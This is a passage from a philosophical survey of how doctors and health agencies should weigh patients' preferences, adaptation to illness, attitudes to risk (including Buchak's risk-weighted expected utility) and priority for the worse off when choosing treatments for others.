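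That seems defensible for a single patient. Nobody has measured how happy she would be after each treatment, so there is little evidence to weigh against her answer, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore it. Hersch's objection is much stronger when a health service has thousands of survey answers from the public that conflict with thousands of reports from patients.

### Removing the errors from preferences

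If errors make preferences unreliable, one response is to remove the errors. Many behavioural economists have proposed this because their experiments show that choices depend on things that have no bearing on anyone's good. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive, the late choosers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, though their hunger that day was a poor reason to want one the next week.

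Behavioural welfare economics tries to work out what people would have chosen without such influences, and treats the result as the measure of their welfare. The best-known version is in *Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. They want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker apply the idea to medicine. They imagine a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's old, inconsistent survey answers about gambles. They propose a statistical model that estimates how the patient distorts probabilities and losses, then removes the distortions.

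Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a phrase they take from Hausman, and they doubt that there is always a pure preference to find. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still find that neither logic nor the facts settle how to weigh the enjoyment against his health. If so, he makes no mistake in taking whichever dessert catches his eye, and his choices will depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's do. Removing all of Joe's errors would not reveal whether he really prefers cake or fruit.

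They conclude that behavioural welfare economists treat each of us as a perfectly consistent chooser, an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. No psychological theory explains how such an agent would form its preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) finds no explicit consensus, even among supporters of the method, on what purified preferences are.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, first responded by questioning these criticisms. He thought that if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional binges, we can tell that health matters more to him than sweets, without supposing there is another person inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe regrets the cake when he is standing in front of a mirror and isn't hungry. If he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake,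 he might have regretted having the fruit. To favor his judgment at the mirror, we would already have to know which of his moods shows what is good for him.

By 2022, when he published *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman had come to agree with his critics about the inner agent. He now separates two kinds of apparent mistake. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks from a cup without knowing that the wine is poisoned. Given what else she wants, we know what she would have preferred if she had known, so correcting her preference is straightforward. Hausman's friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, ate two helpings of chocolate mousse and regretted it the next morning, but she had no false beliefs about the mousse. Calling her morning preference the true one assumes that she has a fixed ranking. She probably doesn't, since people often form their preferences only when they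 have to choose.

Hausman still thinks Mary's second helping was a mistake, because so much sugar is generally bad for people like her. A cafeteria may use such a rule to justify putting the fruit in front, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. This works well for a default that is easy to refuse, but it's less useful to the doctor. He can get the 40 per cent he started with from a rule about what benefits most patients, but he asked the patient because she might be an exception.

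Fumagalli defends informed preferences against the same attack, but goes further than Hausman in holding that satisfying them is part of what well-being is. He relies on the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method, which does not assume that anyone has a complete ranking of options. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each over the other, the method does not rank them unless some of her choices rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding of the options. Suppose our patient matches the slight impairment with an 85 per cent chance of full health on Monday and a 92 per cent chance on Thursday, and understood the question both times. A researcher using this method should report a range from 0.85 to 0.92. A range is less convenient for calculating QALYs, but a single figure would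 imply that her preferences are more precise than they are.

Infante and colleagues' argument also applies to Savage, the leading example of someone correcting his own preferences. After giving the inconsistent answers to Allais's questions, Savage asked himself a simpler one, whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, and he changed one of his earlier answers to fit. Infante and colleagues don't object to this change. But he could have trusted his other answers instead, and nothing shows that his reasoning led to the only correct result. If he had started from a different question, his "corrected" preferences might have implied different sizes for the same benefits.

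They do allow a more modest use of the statistical correction. An economist who models unemployment may have to assign one home address to someone who has two, without claiming that it is the person's real home. A doctor who has to decide for an unconscious patient could likewise make her inconsistent answers consistent, but he should not tell her family that he has discovered what she really wanted.

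### Do people know what a health state is like?

Almost everyone in this dispute would correct a plain factual error like Gertrude's, so it matters how often people make such errors when they value health states in surveys. Most respondents have never experienced the states they value.

Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, compared the public's expectations with patients' experience. They gave 62 members of the public descriptions of six health states from the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that grades problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on five levels. For each state, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they would be able to do what they wanted, enjoy life, be independent, be satisfied with their relationships and avoid being a burden. Karimi and colleagues used an online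 survey of 8,022 people in six countries, about four fifths of whom had a diagnosed illness, to estimate how someone in each state typically fares in the same five respects.

The six states form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair in five respects gave 75 comparisons in which the public's order could differ from the patients'. Forty of these were very easy tests, because one state was at least as bad as the other on every part of the questionnaire. Of the 35 harder comparisons, the public's order differed in 8 (23 per cent).

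Five of the eight comparisons involved the same two states. The public expected moderate problems with walking to be worse than moderate problems with usual activities, such as work or housework, but the patients' reports implied the opposite in all five respects. A patient who made this mistake might overrate a treatment that helped her walk further and underrate one that helped her go back to work. In two more comparisons, the public expected severe anxiety or depression to harm enjoyment and relationships less than a state with much worse physical problems but milder anxiety or depression. The patients' reports again implied the opposite.

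These results are suggestive at best. The sample was small, two thirds of its members had degrees, and the design did not allow a test of statistical significance. The questions also differed. The public said whether they would be able to enjoy life, while survey respondents said how happy they had felt the day before. The survey also compared different people, so if depressed people describe everything more gloomily, including their friendships, it would exaggerate depression's effect on friendships. On the other hand, the study compared only the order of the states. Someone can rank them correctly and still badly misjudge the distances between them, and choices between gambles depend on those distances.

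Other studies comparing the values that patients and the public put on health states have conflicting results. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* pooled 40 comparisons from 30 studies and found that patients gave higher values by 0.20 of a standard deviation, usually considered a small difference. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* found a gap of only 0.01 between patients' values for their own health and the public's values for imagined health.

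The two analyses may conflict partly because they included different studies. The one that found no gap included studies in which patients only filled in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, and researchers took the value for their answers from a published table. These tables usually record the public's valuations, so such studies can hide a difference between patients and the public. The analysis that found a gap excluded such studies, which makes it the better guide to what patients themselves think.

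A small average gap between patients and the public can also hide larger disagreements about particular problems. *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?* reports on 1,700 people with rheumatism or diabetes in Germany and Spain, who made a series of choices between descriptions of health. In both countries, patients gave more weight than the public did to mobility, self-care or usual activities.

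The usual explanation for patients' higher values is adaptation. People who lose the use of their legs learn new ways of getting about, take up activities they can do sitting down, and may eventually stop comparing every day with their life before. Karimi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the public finds this hard to foresee and overestimates how much some health problems reduce subjective well-being (how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives). They also suggest that people asked to imagine ten years in a health state may instead be thinking about the shock of falling ill.

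Attention probably contributes too. Infante and colleagues mention work by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman which found that people judging their lives as a whole give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. Someone imagining being bedridden thinks about the bed and overlooks the news, friends and meals that a person who has been bedridden for five years also thinks about. The workers who chose snacks made a similar error over a much shorter time when they judged next week's hunger by their present hunger.

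An error of this kind matters to the choice between treatments only if it changes the differences between the outcomes. Suppose the utilities in the original example are correct, so that both treatments are worth 0.65, but the patient fails to foresee how she would adapt to being bedridden and puts the very severe impairment at 0.2 instead of 0.3. Treatment B now looks worth only 0.6, and she will choose A although the two are equally good for her. If she also underrates the severe impairment by the same amount, putting it at 0.3 instead of 0.4, both treatments look worth 0.6 and she is indifferent, as she should be. So a doctor needs to know whether healthy people are more pessimistic about some disabilities than about others, not just that they are too pessimistic about disability.

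All this assumes that the patients are right, but they may have lowered their expectations. Hersch cites Amartya Sen's examples of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who are all satisfied with their lives. Few of us would conclude that their lives are going well. Someone who has given up hope of leaving her bed might be satisfied in the same way.

Patients may also use the scale differently. A woman who called her life 8 out of 10 before her illness and calls it 7 now may mean that it is 7 by the standards of people who can't get up. If a healthy person's idea of 7 is much better than that, the small drop in her rating greatly understates her loss. Researchers call such changes response shift. They can partly avoid the problem by using the standard gamble, in which the scale always runs from death to full health and nobody has to decide what a 7 means. But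 a patient who answers a standard gamble has to imagine full health, which she may not have had for twenty years, and she could be as wrong about it as a healthy person is about being bedridden.

Lowered expectations distort patients' answers less when the questions are about particular facts, such as how often they see friends or whether they can cook for themselves. But these facts would not settle every case, because two observers could agree on everything a bedridden woman does and feels in a week and still disagree about whether her contentment shows that she is well off or only that she has stopped wanting more.

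Public bodies still have to choose whose valuations to use. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends the general public's, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency has said it prefers those of people who have the condition. Suppose that the public gives being bedridden a weight of 0.3 and that bedridden people give it 0.5. A treatment that restored a bedridden person to full health for ten years would be worth 7 QALYs by the public's figure and 5 by the patients'. A treatment that kept her alive but bedridden for ten more years would be worth 3 by the public's figure and 5 by the patients'. The patients' higher weight therefore raises the value of extending their lives and lowers the value of curing them. Further surveys could make both weights more precise, but to choose between them an agency would have to decide how much of the patients' contentment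 to count as well-being. Hausman and McPherson hoped economists could avoid this kind of question.

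## The view that attitudes to risk are separate from benefit

A patient can understand her options perfectly, think only of her own good, and still choose the treatment with the smaller expected benefit. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, imagines a patient with a life-threatening condition who must choose between two treatments. Neither would affect her quality of life, and she values each remaining year equally. Treatment 1 will certainly shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise will not shorten it at all.

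Treatment 2 has the smaller expected loss, at 1.8 years (a tenth of 18) compared with 2 years for treatment 1. But she might well take treatment 1 because she doesn't want to risk losing 18 years, and it is hard to say what mistake she would be making. Thoma finds it intuitive that either choice is rational. If that is right, what someone should choose depends on her attitude to risk as well as on how much she values the outcomes and how likely they are. Her attitude to risk is how much extra weight she gives to the worse or better possible outcomes, beyond their probabilities.

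### Risk-weighted utility

The best-known theory that allows for such attitudes is risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains it by calculating ordinary expected utility in an unusual way. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the patient is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that improvement. With treatment 2, she loses 18 years at worst and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping all 18, so the result is −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8, as before.

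Buchak lets people adjust the chance before multiplying. If the outcomes o₁, o₂, … oₙ run from worst to best, and pₖ is the chance of an outcome at least as good as oₖ, the risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

u(o₁) + r(p₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + r(p₃)[u(o₃) − u(o₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It must give an impossible improvement no weight and a certain one full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never fall as the chance rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives a 90 per cent chance of an improvement a weight of only 0.81. Treatment 2 then scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, which is worse than −2.

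| Attitude to risk | Weight of a 90% chance | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 0.81 | −2 | −3.42 | Treatment 1 |
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 0.90 | −2 | −1.80 | Treatment 2 |
| Daring, r(p) = √p | 0.95 | −2 | −0.92 | Treatment 2 |

She could be much less cautious than this and still choose treatment 1, which ranks higher whenever she gives a 90 per cent chance a weight below 8/9, or about 0.889. She may also agree with her doctor that the chance of the bad outcome is exactly 10 per cent, and choose treatment 1 because she cares more about what happens to her if she is unlucky.

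Buchak argues that this can be rational because, once we know how good and how likely each outcome is, we still have to combine these facts into a single value for the gamble. Taking the average is one way, but she sees no special reason to prefer it. She compares the choice to dividing benefits among one's possible future selves, some of whom will be worse off than others. She also thinks caution can be unreasonable even when a person's preferences are consistent. Someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident, for example, gives too little weight to everything that would probably go well.

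### What a cautious choice leaves open

Expected utility theory can also fit the choice of treatment 1, but only if losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad for the patient as losing 2. She says every year counts equally, which makes it nine times as bad. So anyone who insists on the theory must either reject her account or accept that the "utility" in the calculation partly reflects her caution and therefore doesn't measure the size of the benefits.

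A second patient might choose treatment 1 for a different reason. She has young children, and losing 18 years would mean missing their whole childhood. She has no special dislike of risk, but for her those 18 years are worth fifteen times as much as the 2. Treatment 1 therefore has the greater expected benefit for her, while treatment 2 has the greater expected benefit for the cautious patient. A doctor who knows only that both patients chose treatment 1 cannot tell which of them is giving up expected benefit to avoid a risk.

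Quality-adjusted life-year weights derived from the standard gamble face the same difficulty because, as Thoma points out, the method assumes that people are neutral about risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between living with her condition and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. The usual weight for her condition is 0.9, but if her risk function is r(p) = p², the risk-weighted formula gives 0.81.

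Researchers could try to separate the two influences by asking about many gambles, as Otsuka would if he had to give up independence. But even if they found that treatment 2 has the greater expected benefit for a patient who prefers treatment 1, they could still disagree about which treatment is the better prospect for her. On one view, which Thoma finds in Buchak's work, people's attitudes to risk help to determine which gambles are in their interests, so treatment 1 is better for a cautious patient. Buchak and Jacob Nebel have since developed a different account. On their account, if people with different reasonable attitudes to risk would rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which is better for the patient, whatever her own attitude.

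In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) prove that no method of assessing how well off a person is can meet three requirements at once: being rational, respecting her preferences, and leaving out her attitude to risk when no risk is involved. So if a health agency follows patients' risk attitudes when it compares gambles, but ignores them when it values a condition that someone will certainly have, it has to compromise on rationality somewhere.

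### Choosing for someone whose attitude is known or unknown

Suppose someone else must choose between treatments 1 and 2 for the cautious patient, and agrees with her about how bad and how likely each outcome would be. Thoma distinguishes three answers to what he should do. He might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, including his own, in which case he may pick either treatment. He might be morally required to use one particular attitude whatever the patient thinks, and if that attitude is risk neutrality, he must pick treatment 2. Or he might have to choose as she would, and pick treatment 1.

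Buchak thinks we should defer to a person's attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise choose cautiously for them. She asks what you should do for an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle.

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Apply heat | Relief | Intense pain |
| Apply ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

You might reasonably choose heat for your own shoulder. But if you are treating someone else and don't know how he feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. If you know he would take the gamble, she thinks you should apply heat. Under her Risk Principle, you defer to the person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume he has the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

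She contrasts this with buying him an ice cream when you don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavour is a natural default, and learning that most people prefer chocolate would be a good reason to buy it. But if a sizeable minority would refuse the heat, she thinks you shouldn't apply it just because most people would take the risk.

Buchak defends the default by considering what you could say afterwards to the person you treated. If you apply heat and he is in agony, he can ask why you didn't use ice. You could reply that heat would have relieved a spasm, but that sounds irresponsible. If you apply ice and he turns out to have a spasm, he can complain that heat would have cured him. But you can answer that heat might have caused him intense pain, which is a much better excuse. Bad results need a stronger justification than disappointing ones. Disappointing results still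 need some justification, though, so the default isn't to consider only the worst that could happen.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak, in her work on climate change, considers it reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but thinks this is close to the limit. By that standard, a stranger choosing between treatments A and B would have to be very cautious. He would have to supply treatment A, which helps if the very severe impairment is coming, unless curing the slight impairment was at least five times as large a benefit. If he then learned that the patient was indifferent, he could supply either. Otsuka's chooser doesn't know what the patient prefers and has no time to ask, so by Buchak's principle he would have to choose treatment A, even if he knew that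 the two benefits were equally large.

One possible defence of the default is that it gives priority to whichever of the patient's possible future selves turns out worst off. But Thoma asks why this concern for the unlucky self should disappear once we learn that the patient is daring. Buchak can answer that the patient's willingness to take the risk justifies taking it, and that the patient could hardly reject this justification if she were unlucky. That is a good answer, but it relies mainly on respect for the patient's will rather than on fairness between her possible selves.

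Philosophers also disagree about whether caution is the right default for people who are already badly off. According to Thoma, Hecht argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we may gamble on her behalf if the gamble offers a chance of lifting her to a minimally decent life. Jonker, in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, instead takes vulnerability as a reason for special caution. Both positions are plausible in medicine, because a bedridden patient may have little to lose from an experimental operation, or may be barely coping and unable to bear any further loss.

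In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that choosing a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among different people. She presented a general scheme for such choices, whether or not the person's attitude to risk is known, and several specific versions of it. Her earlier paper had used the cautious default to argue for giving extra weight to the interests of those who are worse off. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects that argument, partly because it requires people choosing principles for their society to reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. His objection could succeed without affecting the advice about the shoulder.

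### May a chooser be more cautious than the patient?

Bovens denies that we must always defer, even to a patient whose preferences are fully informed and ideally rational. In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (Bovens, 2014) he replies directly to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, who thought a stranger had strong reason to share the patient's indifference. He thinks that good people find it harder to accept a loss when they have gambled with someone else's welfare than when they have gambled with their own. They may therefore choose more cautiously for others, and may tell the patient that they can't let such a bad outcome "happen on my watch". (Parfit also appeals to caution, in an argument that belongs to the next section.)

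Bovens gives a way to measure the extra caution. Suppose a gamble offers someone an even chance of a utility of 16 or 4, on a scale that already reflects her own attitude to risk. She finds it as good as 10 for certain. A cautious person choosing for her might instead average the square roots of the two numbers and square the result, which gives (½ × 4 + ½ × 2)² = 9. He would therefore choose a certain 9.5 for her over the gamble, although she would prefer the gamble. Bovens considers this extra caution permissible but not obligatory.

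Bovens takes his medical example in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* from a 2016 study by Johnson and Rehavi, which found that women who were doctors had fewer unscheduled caesarean sections than other women. A caesarean is often the safer option when labour becomes difficult, though recovery takes longer. Bovens suggests that obstetricians carry out the wishes of patients who are doctors, but feel that they are making the decision themselves for other patients, and so take fewer risks with them. He admits that the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, so the cause may instead be that caesareans are more profitable.

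Even if the explanation were right, it would show only how obstetricians behave. Thoma raises two difficulties for the claim that this behaviour is permissible. If the reason for caution is that the doctor would feel terrible, then his feelings are one of the outcomes, and he is no longer choosing purely on the patient's behalf. But if it is up to him which attitude to risk to use, he should be allowed to be more daring than the patient as well as more cautious, and Bovens doesn't want to say that.

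Mogensen adds that replacing someone's reasonable attitude to risk with your own is much like paternalism. A paternalist typically believes that he knows better, but a doctor who overrules his patient while accepting that her attitude is as reasonable as his own lacks even that justification. The objection is weaker if the patient has left the decision to him.

### Should doctors defer to patients' attitudes to risk?

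Doctors already defer to patients about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the usual reasons for this, autonomy and beneficence, apply equally to patients' attitudes to risk. A doctor who has to choose for a patient can respect the patient's autonomy by choosing as the patient would have, which depends partly on the patient's attitude to risk. Beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's well-being. Makins sees no reason to treat preferences about risk differently from preferences about outcomes here, whether well-being consists in satisfied preferences or preferences are only evidence of it.

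The argument from autonomy seems the stronger of the two. The cautious patient in Thoma's example prefers treatment 1, although she values every year equally and would lose fewer years on average with treatment 2. If her preference is supposed to be evidence that treatment 1 is better for her, we need to know what is better about it.

Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Buchak regards it as purely instrumental, a way of getting what one wants. The patient wants years of life, and her caution is her way of pursuing them. Other philosophers, including Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, think that people care about chances in themselves. On their view, the patient wants to keep her years and also wants to avoid facing a 10 per cent chance of losing 18 of them.

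Suppose a doctor gives her treatment 2 against her wishes, and by luck she loses no years of life. She has everything she wanted if she was cautious only in order to live longer, but if she minded the risk itself, she has still lost something because the doctor exposed her to it.

Deference is easy to defend if people value chances for their own sake, because whatever reason we have to respect their other preferences, whether it concerns benefit or autonomy, also applies to their preferences about risk. But attitudes to risk would then not be fully separate from benefit. With Treatment 1, the patient would lose more years on average but avoid a risk that she minds, so it might have the greater expected benefit. She might mind this risk even if she never had to think about it, so avoiding it is different from avoiding weeks of worry, which is an ordinary bad outcome that any theory can count.

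If an attitude to risk is purely instrumental, the argument from benefit fails. A doctor who chooses treatment 2 is pursuing exactly what the patient wants, but with a different, reasonable attitude to risk. The argument from autonomy might survive, but Thoma doubts it. If you always take the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, someone shopping for you has no reason to copy this habit, and it would not be disrespectful to take the other lettuce. Caution may matter more than such a habit, since it can be an important part of someone's character. Even so, a cautious person might be happy for somebody more daring to act for her.

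Makins develops a reply from two awkward cases. One patient always avoids risks with her health and wishes she didn't, because she keeps missing out on benefits. Another is a habitual gambler who thinks himself foolhardy. A doctor would be wrong to copy either patient's attitude to risk. Makins concludes that doctors should defer to the attitude a patient would want to have, which may differ from the one she shows in her choices. This also helps answer the objection about lettuces, because someone can have desires about her attitude to risk even if the attitude itself is not a desire.

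The revision handles the two patients well, but it doesn't fully answer Thoma. A patient might be glad that she is cautious without wanting her doctor to be cautious for her. A doctor who has time could ask her how she would like him to choose. If she answers, he can follow her instructions without settling whether her caution is instrumental.

### When everyone prefers what is sure to turn out worse

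Deference is harder to maintain when one decision affects several people. Someone who defers to each patient individually seems committed to a principle called ex ante Pareto, which says that if everyone affected prefers one risky option to another, whoever chooses for them should prefer it too. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the risk will turn out.) This principle can conflict with choosing what is sure to have the better result, even though it seems almost impossible to deny.

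In an earlier version of his paper, Mogensen (2022) describes two people who both have the risk function r(p) = p². Either each gets a well-being of 5 for certain, or a coin toss gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both prefer the certain 5. Yet their total well-being is sure to be 11 with the toss and only 10 without it. Someone who cares about equality can reply that the higher total isn't better, since it leaves one person with 0.

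That reply is not always available. As Thoma reports, Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that once people may have attitudes to risk that aren't neutral, ex ante Pareto conflicts with choosing what is sure to turn out better. The conflict arises in an invented example where a cautious patient has r(p) = p², a daring one has r(p) = √p, and the numbers are amounts of well-being.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
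| Policy X | Cautious 4, daring 0 | Cautious 4, daring 10 |
| Policy Y | Cautious 1, daring 5 | Cautious 11, daring 5 |

Policy X gives the cautious patient 4 for certain, while policy Y is worth 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 to her. The daring patient values X at about 0.71 × 10 = 7.1 and Y at 5. Both prefer X. But if the coin lands heads, X leaves one patient at 4 and the other at 0, while Y leaves one at 5 and the other at 1. If it lands tails, X leads to 10 and 4, and Y to 11 and 5. Either way, the better-off and worse-off positions are each one unit higher under Y, and the gap between them is the same. Unless it matters which patient is in which position, Y is sure to turn out better.

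The conflict disappears if the chooser ignores both patients' attitudes to risk and compares the policies by expected well-being. Policy Y is then better for the cautious patient, by 6 to 4, and equally good for the daring one. A defender of deference can still favour X because each patient would have accepted its risks, but must justify this by appealing to respect for the patients, since X will not produce the better outcome.

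Mogensen uses this conflict against attempts to extend Buchak's cautious default to large groups. Richard Pettigrew proposes combining everyone's attitudes into one, with extra weight for the more cautious, and applying it to the total well-being that each policy might produce. In the example, this would favour Y whatever the combined attitude was, because Y has the higher total in either outcome. Pettigrew accepts that his method can overrule a unanimous preference. He argues that we have to justify only our choice of risk attitude to the people affected, not the final decision. Mogensen finds this implausible, because if we consider people's attitudes out of respect for them, it is strange to choose a policy they would all reject. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects similarly to Buchak's own argument about distribution. He thinks it leads both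 to choices that everyone would rationally oppose and to choices that guarantee worse distributions.

Buchak also applies the default to policies that mainly affect future generations, since nobody knows their attitudes to risk. Mogensen objects that many such policies affect who will exist. To respect a person's attitude, we would have to work out what a policy is worth to her across all its possible outcomes, but he thinks she has no level of well-being in an outcome where she never exists. One possible fix is to consider only the outcomes in which she exists and then combine the results. But in an example from the earlier version, this lowers a policy's score from 6.67 to 4.55 merely because the policy might add one more person with a life worth living.

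Health agencies face a more ordinary version of the conflict. They often measure QALYs with questions that involve no risk and then take the expected total. Thoma notes that this amounts to being neutral about risk on everyone's behalf. Suppose 10,000 patients need treatment 1 or treatment 2, their risks are independent, and all of them are cautious enough to prefer treatment 1. With treatment 1, they would lose 20,000 years of life in total. With treatment 2, they would lose about 18,000, all among the roughly one thousand patients who were unlucky. Choosing treatment 2 would almost certainly save about 2,000 years of life, but the agency would have to explain to every patient why she could not have the treatment she wanted.

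## The view that expected benefit does not settle what to do for another

Suppose we could measure exactly how much someone can expect to gain from each of her options, and the measure already allowed for her attitude to risk. Otsuka thinks a stranger who wants to do right by her may choose the option with the larger expected gain, at least when nobody else's interests are at stake. Prioritarians think this choice would sometimes be wrong.

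### The one-child case

Otsuka and Voorhoeve imagine a parent who has lost a job and has new offers in a city and a suburb. The parent's only child, Cathy, is a healthy teenager with an even chance of developing a serious physical disability. In the city she would have a cramped home and a mediocre school, but specialists could treat her if she became disabled. In the suburb she would have open spaces and an excellent school but no specialist treatment. The move is permanent, and the parent has to decide before anyone knows whether Cathy will become disabled.

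| | Cathy healthy (probability ½) | Cathy disabled (probability ½) | Expected well-being | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 | 6.995 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 | 6.922 |

The first two columns give Cathy's lifetime well-being, as measured by idealised preferences, so someone choosing purely for her sake would prefer the suburb, by 50 to 49.5.

Taking the square root of each outcome before averaging is a simple way to give priority to the worse off, and it reverses the result. Going from 30 to 39 raises the square root by about 0.77, while going from 60 to 70 raises it by only about 0.62. Many other weightings would also favor the city. Cathy gains 9 from the city if she is disabled and 10 from the suburb if she is healthy, so the city is better whenever a unit in the lower range matters more than 10/9 times as much as a unit in the higher one.

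In the two-treatment case the patient was indifferent, so even the slightest priority for the worse off broke the tie, but here that priority overrules a preference. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that a parent who chose the suburb could justify the choice to Cathy however things turned out, because the parent had weighed the two possible benefits only in terms of Cathy's interests and had done the best thing for her, given what anyone knew at the time. They see no reason against choosing the suburb, as long as we consider Cathy in isolation from everyone else.

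### The dispute over intuitions

Porter doesn't share the intuition behind this. He finds it "not at all counterintuitive" that a stranger should give the patient in the two-treatment case the treatment for the very severe impairment, even if she slightly prefers the other, because the former could save her from spending her life in bed. He thinks helping her matters more if she develops the worse condition, simply because it is worse.

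Algander and Reisner object that the moral premise, that a third party may always maximise one person's expected utility, contradicts prioritarianism, so assuming it begs the question. The premise might still be true, but it needs an argument. Otsuka concedes that he and Voorhoeve originally made the claim "without argument", and he tries to supply one with a revised example.

He replaces the parent with an aunt, since the suburb might seem right only because parents have a special duty to promote their children's interests. The aunt is a manager at the firm where the child's step-parent works. She must immediately post the step-parent to the city or the suburb, without knowing what her nephew would like. Otsuka stipulates that she and her nephew have the same ideally rational preferences. The nephew would then prefer the suburb for himself, the aunt would prefer it if she were in his position,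 and he would rationally want her to choose it for him. Since these preferences are already reasonably cautious, Otsuka finds it very hard to see how choosing the suburb could be wrong.

Otsuka also accuses prioritarians of double counting. His example of the two headaches suggested that the nephew's ideal preferences may already give extra weight to help in the worse outcome. If the aunt added her own extra weight, she would count the same consideration twice. But a prioritarian can reply that the nephew's preferences determine how much the relief would benefit him, while the aunt's weighting determines how much a benefit of that size matters morally. Otsuka's charge is fair only if the size of a benefit settles its moral importance, which prioritarians deny.

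### Caution on someone else's behalf

Parfit defends the prioritarian choice by appealing to caution. In his version of the two-treatment case, the patient is an unconscious man called Dick, and curing the slight condition would benefit him slightly more than partly curing the severe one. When we don't know what someone would prefer, Parfit writes, "we may believe that we ought to be cautious, or risk averse". It would be wrong to take some risks for Dick that he could rationally take for himself. (Buchak's cautious default gives similar advice.)

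Otsuka replies that Parfit relies on the popularity of a different idea, that we shouldn't expose other people to risks merely because we would happily run them ourselves. Parfit's own claim is that we shouldn't expose people to risks that they could rationally choose to run, which is much less obvious.

Otsuka also describes a case in which caution and priority conflict. You come across an injured stranger in the wilderness who is equally likely to wake up in full health or very severely disabled. You could give him a treatment that would make the disability somewhat less severe, but if he was going to wake up healthy, it would cause a minor stroke and leave him slightly impaired. That loss would be slightly bigger than the possible gain. A prioritarian would treat him, since the gain would come when he was much worse off. But a cautious person would probably leave him alone for fear of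 causing the stroke. Otsuka concludes that our intuitions about caution mostly concern responsibility for our actions, and that they don't support giving extra weight to bad outcomes as such.

This is a good reason to doubt Parfit's appeal to common opinion, but it doesn't help the aunt. Whichever branch she picks, she will have acted, so a reluctance to cause harm favours neither. Parfit could say that she should still care more about the worse outcomes, however they would come about. He would then have to defend that as a separate principle, and explain why prioritarians give the same extra weight when there is no risk to be cautious about.

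Parfit also thinks that Dick himself could rationally choose the treatment for the severe condition, because it is only expectably worse for him. There is a one in two chance that it would be better for him, and it would be better in the case where he was badly off. Parfit needs Dick's choice to be rational because he accepts that we shouldn't treat people in ways they couldn't rationally choose. But it can't be rational if we grant Otsuka's measure, on which a treatment that Dick would choose after ideal deliberation about his own interests can't have the lower expected utility. A prioritarian who accepts the measure therefore has to say that it can be right to treat someone in a way that he couldn't rationally choose for purely self-interested reasons.

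### Better for her, or simply better

Some prioritarians accept this and defend it by distinguishing personal value from impersonal value, which is not relative to any particular person's point of view. The suburb has more personal value because it is the better prospect for Cathy. The city may still have more impersonal value because it does more for her in the outcome where she would be worst off.

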